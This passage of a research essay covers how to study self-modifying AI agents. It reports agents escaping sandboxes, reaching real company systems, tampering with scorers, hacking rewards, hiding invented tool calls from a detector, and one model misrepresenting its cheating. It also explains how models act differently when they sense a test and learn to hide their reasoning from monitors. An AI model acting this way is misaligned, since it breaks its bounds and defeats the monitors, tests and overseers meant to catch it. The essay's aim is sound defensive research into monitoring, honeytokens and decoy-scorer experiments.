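| Remove text that grants broad authority or asks for a thorough search | Fell by 23 to 26 points in five of six models |
| Name the type of sandbox and list six rules | Fell by 68% to 96% of its original level |
| Add a tool for reporting weaknesses | Fell by 7 to 33 points |
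| Combine the rules, the reporting tool and checks on each action | Fell to between 0% and 3.7% of scenarios |

One of the six rules requires the model to stop and say so when it lacks something the task needs. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese site DoNews, says the rules alone brought the four newer models down to about 2% or less.

Cutting the rate from 25% to 2% with a few sentences of rules is useful to anyone who deploys these models, but it also hides the tendency from researchers. They would see one case in every 50 trials on average, instead of one in every four. In a self-modifying system, the rules might also be in a prompt that the agent can rewrite, so a later version could lose them and return to something like the higher rate. Tests that always include the rules would not detect this risk.

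Instructions haven't always worked so well. The warning in STOP had no measurable effect, and the DGM agent that removed its markers had been explicitly told not to. Anthropic isn't sure why its newer models misuse outside material less, but according to 杨, its researchers think training on boundaries may have helped. They also caution that Siren's percentages don't measure the risk in real use.

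### Signalling that someone is watching

Some safeguards are visible to the agent. For example, SICA's overseer inserts messages into the agent's context, and a warning about a protected file reveals that someone cares about the file. If an agent behaves differently when it notices such signs, researchers will record only how it behaves when it is aware of being observed.

At least one recent model seems to cheat less when told that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports tests in which Claude models could cheat on a task with an obvious trap. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The post describes a few days' work on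 one trap and calls the results very tentative, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is large enough to take seriously.

Models don't always behave better when they know they are being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured changed the success rate, in one direction if the stated purpose was correct and in the other if it was wrong. The gap between tests and real use was largest in the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

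These results are compatible. The line that peralice added mentions agent behaviour, so an agent could infer the test's purpose as well as its existence. Either way, researchers can't correct for agents' awareness of being tested by assuming that they misbehave more when unobserved.

Researchers need to know how awareness of a test changes a model's behaviour, as well as how often the model notices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 in which readings of the model's internal state showed signs in 43% of transcripts that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. Anthropic reports little about whether this awareness made the choices better or worse.

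This problem takes an unusual form in self-modifying research systems. A DGM agent only performs benchmark tasks and edits its own code, so it has no ordinary use to compare with. Its behaviour under test is its natural behaviour, at least until someone uses the evolved harness on a real project.

### Discarding offenders: does it select for concealment?

Developers who find a tampered version usually delete it and its descendants. A common worry is that this favours tampering that is harder to detect.

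An audit can raise the share of subtle tampering among the versions that survive it, even if no agent gets better at hiding anything. Suppose a run produces 100 tampered versions, 90 obvious and 10 subtle, and an auditor catches 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Nine of each kind survive, so the share of subtle cases rises from 10% to 50%. The audit also removes 82 of the 100 cases, which most developers would consider a good trade.

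The more serious claim is that the search then produces new kinds of concealment. The best evidence from evolutionary search comes from Avida, a system in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune, Misevic and colleagues, 2020) describes how the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to stop the programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent.

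Copying speeds stayed flat for a while, then began to rise again. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to recognise them and stop copying, so the test measured no improvement. Ofria then randomised the inputs. The programs evolved to use their speed-raising tricks only some of the time, which gave them a fair chance of passing the test and copying faster afterwards. Ofria stopped the rise by tracking copying speeds along each lineage in the real environment and deleting any program that outpaced its ancestors.

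The Avida programs had no language model and no awareness of being tested, so selection alone can produce concealment. But it would have much less time to refine concealment in the DGM, which made 80 agents, than in Avida, where populations can run for thousands of generations.

If a rejection message reaches the language model that writes the next edit, the model can read it and change whatever caused the rejection, without waiting for a lucky mutation. The DGM's side experiment is consistent with this, because agents hacked the score more often when they could see the detection code. The experiment is also a small example of the selection effect, because the agent with the perfect score had made invented tool calls invisible to the detector. But this is only one case, and the researchers were penalising invented calls, not tampering. No published run of the DGM, Hyperagents or SICA compares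 a search that discards detected tampering with one that keeps it.

A more direct test comes from reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to earn more reward. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) trained a model on programming tasks that it could cheat on, while a second model monitored its written reasoning for plans to cheat. When they penalised the flagged plans, the model eventually learned to leave such plans out of its reasoning but still cheated at a significant rate.

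This result applies only partly to the DGM and Hyperagents. The penalty changed the model's weights over many updates, while the models in these two systems stay frozen. Discarding a version can change only which harnesses survive and what later versions read, so it can't make the frozen model itself more secretive. An evolved prompt could still produce a similar result, for example by instructing the model to keep its logs brief and leave out failed checks. The risk seems real but smaller per iteration, and developers can reduce it by not showing the agent the auditor's reasons.

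### Leaving the opportunity and containing the consequences

To observe the behaviour they want to study without making the system dangerous, researchers can leave a weakness within the agent's reach and make sure that nothing important depends on it.

One way to let an agent escape while keeping it contained is to put a weak sandbox inside a strong one. According to 杨, Siren does this, so a model that leaves the weakened sandbox is still inside a hardened one. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* describes a benchmark with the same structure, which measures whether an agent can break out of a container when it is trying to. The proof of success is in an outer layer with no known vulnerabilities. Siren instead gives the agent a routine task and measures whether it leaves the sandbox.

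The outer boundary of a nested design has to work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during tests. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but the environment was misconfigured and had internet access. A similar mistake would be worse in a nested design, because the design encourages an agent to cross the inner boundary. Researchers should test the outer boundary before each run.

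Researchers can also record everything without intervening. Anthropic tested its automatic monitor on recordings as well as on live agents. Cross (2026) reports in *AI Agent Escapes Hit 32% Without Guardrails* that the monitor would have blocked the first forbidden read or download in 96% to 100% of the recorded cases of misaligned use. Running the monitor on a recording can't alter the agent's behaviour, so researchers can estimate the monitor's coverage without suppressing the behaviour they want to observe. The replay can't show what the agent would have tried after a block.

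Recording lets people discover harm only after it has happened, and they may not read the log until much later. Anthropic found one of its four incidents in August, seven months after it happened, because its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed a set. Readers may also trust the agent's own account too much. When peralice skimmed attempts that a grader had marked as cheating, Fable 5.2's explanations made the grader seem wrong, but on closer inspection the numbers in them didn't match those in the code.

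Researchers can combine recording with a stopping rule by planting honeytokens, which are tripwires like the fake key described earlier. Anthropic's *Containing AI agents with honeytokens* (2026) presents them as a way to detect and stop agents that exceed their scope or leave their sandbox. In a nested setup, a honeytoken just outside the inner sandbox could silently add a log entry, and one near the outer boundary could end the run.

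A third design gives the agent a decoy scorer that it can change, while a protected scorer elsewhere measures the same work.

### A decoy scorer in a DGM-style run

Suppose researchers repeat the DGM's SWE-bench run with a current model. They put a working copy of the scoring code in a folder that the agent can edit, and the outer loop uses that copy. They also send the agent's patches to a protected scorer on another machine, which the agent can't reach and has no information about.

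A version that doesn't tamper with scoring gets the same score from the protected scorer and the decoy, apart from the occasional unstable test. If a version solves 12 of 60 tasks according to the protected scorer and 42 according to the decoy, the 50-percentage-point gap shows that something has corrupted the decoy's result. The protected scorer must run its checks in a separate environment from the patched code, because a patch that fakes SWE-bench's test output would otherwise corrupt both results.

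Four groups of runs would separate the effects discussed above:

| Group | Can the agent edit the scorer? | Score used to pick parents | Versions that an auditor flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | No | Protected | Kept |
| Open, unrewarded | Yes | Protected | Kept |
| Open, rewarded | Yes | Decoy | Kept |
| Open, rewarded, audited | Yes | Decoy | Discarded |

If agents in the unrewarded group edit the decoy to raise their scores, the closed sandbox kept researchers from seeing a tendency to tamper. If they don't, the researchers should check the record of file reads. Agents that read the scoring code and left it alone provide much better evidence of restraint than agents that never opened the folder, which may not have noticed the opportunity. A second folder of similar but irrelevant code would show how often agents edit nearby files for no particular reason.

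In the rewarded group, a tampered version gets more children. If tampered versions are much more common there than in the unrewarded group, selection is spreading the fault. If the numbers are similar, most cases probably arise independently, and protecting the selection step wouldn't prevent many of them.

To test for concealment in the audited group, the researchers should count how many new tampering edits the auditor catches, including those in versions that it then discards. Counting only surviving versions would make concealment appear to rise even if nothing had changed, as in the example with 100 versions. Suppose the auditor catches 75% of new cases early in the run in both rewarded groups. If late in the run it still catches 75% in the group that keeps flagged versions, but only 40% in the group that discards them, then discarding has favoured concealment. If it still catches 75%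 in both groups, the audit has only reduced the amount of tampering. The researchers can identify the tampered versions from the gap between the two scores, but they must not act on this information during the run.

The costs differ a lot between these questions. Roesner and Kohno found that specialised tools appeared within 12 generations. If cost scales with the number of iterations, a 12-iteration run would cost about $3,300 at the DGM's original prices, and five runs in each of the first three groups would cost about $50,000. With so few runs, only a large difference would be convincing. For example, if tampering appeared in four of five runs in one group and none of five in another, chance would produce a difference that large slightly less than 5% of the time.

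Answering the concealment question requires longer runs. Reliably distinguishing a rate of 75% from one of 40% takes about 30 tampered edits per group, or more if many come from one branch. Five full-length runs in each of the two rewarded groups would cost about $220,000 and might still not produce enough tampered edits.

To save money, researchers could start by skipping the search and asking the starting agent for 300 independent edits, with the decoy in reach, without scoring them on the benchmark. If none of the edits touched the decoy, researchers could be 95% confident that the starting agent touches it in less than about 1% of edits, though later versions might behave differently.

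Nobody should reuse the agents afterwards. Roesner and Kohno found that contamination often persisted when they evolved a poisoned agent further on clean benchmarks, so a few good generations wouldn't make an agent from the open groups safe to deploy.

### Would a planted opportunity reveal natural behaviour?

An agent might treat a decoy as a test or as an invitation. If it finds a scorer in an editable folder with no explanation, it might assume that it is supposed to improve the scorer. In Siren, a few sentences about authority and thoroughness in the prompt changed the results by more than 20 points, so a researcher could get very different answers by adjusting the prompt.

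There is some evidence that tests with obvious traps underestimate cheating. On a benchmark of traps that peralice helps develop, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of attempts, against about 30% for Opus 5.5. peralice also gave Fable 5.2 a real benchmark task with unintended, exploitable flaws, and raised the target score so that honest work would rarely reach it. Fable 5.2 cheated there too, and seemed to exploit weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5. It had apparently become better at avoiding traps without becoming much more honest. This second test used only one task, and the raised target may have encouraged cheating.

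Accidental flaws make better decoys than invented ones. Self-modifying systems already have at least one, the Git history that exposed Polyglot's hidden tests and solutions. Researchers could restore this leak inside a strong outer sandbox and run the old DGM and Hyperagents code with newer models. They know what the exploit looks like in the logs, and the leak is in a place that real developers overlooked. Newer models may have read about it, though, since Roesner and Kohno published it in September 2026. An unpublished flaw would be a better test, but researchers would first have to find one.
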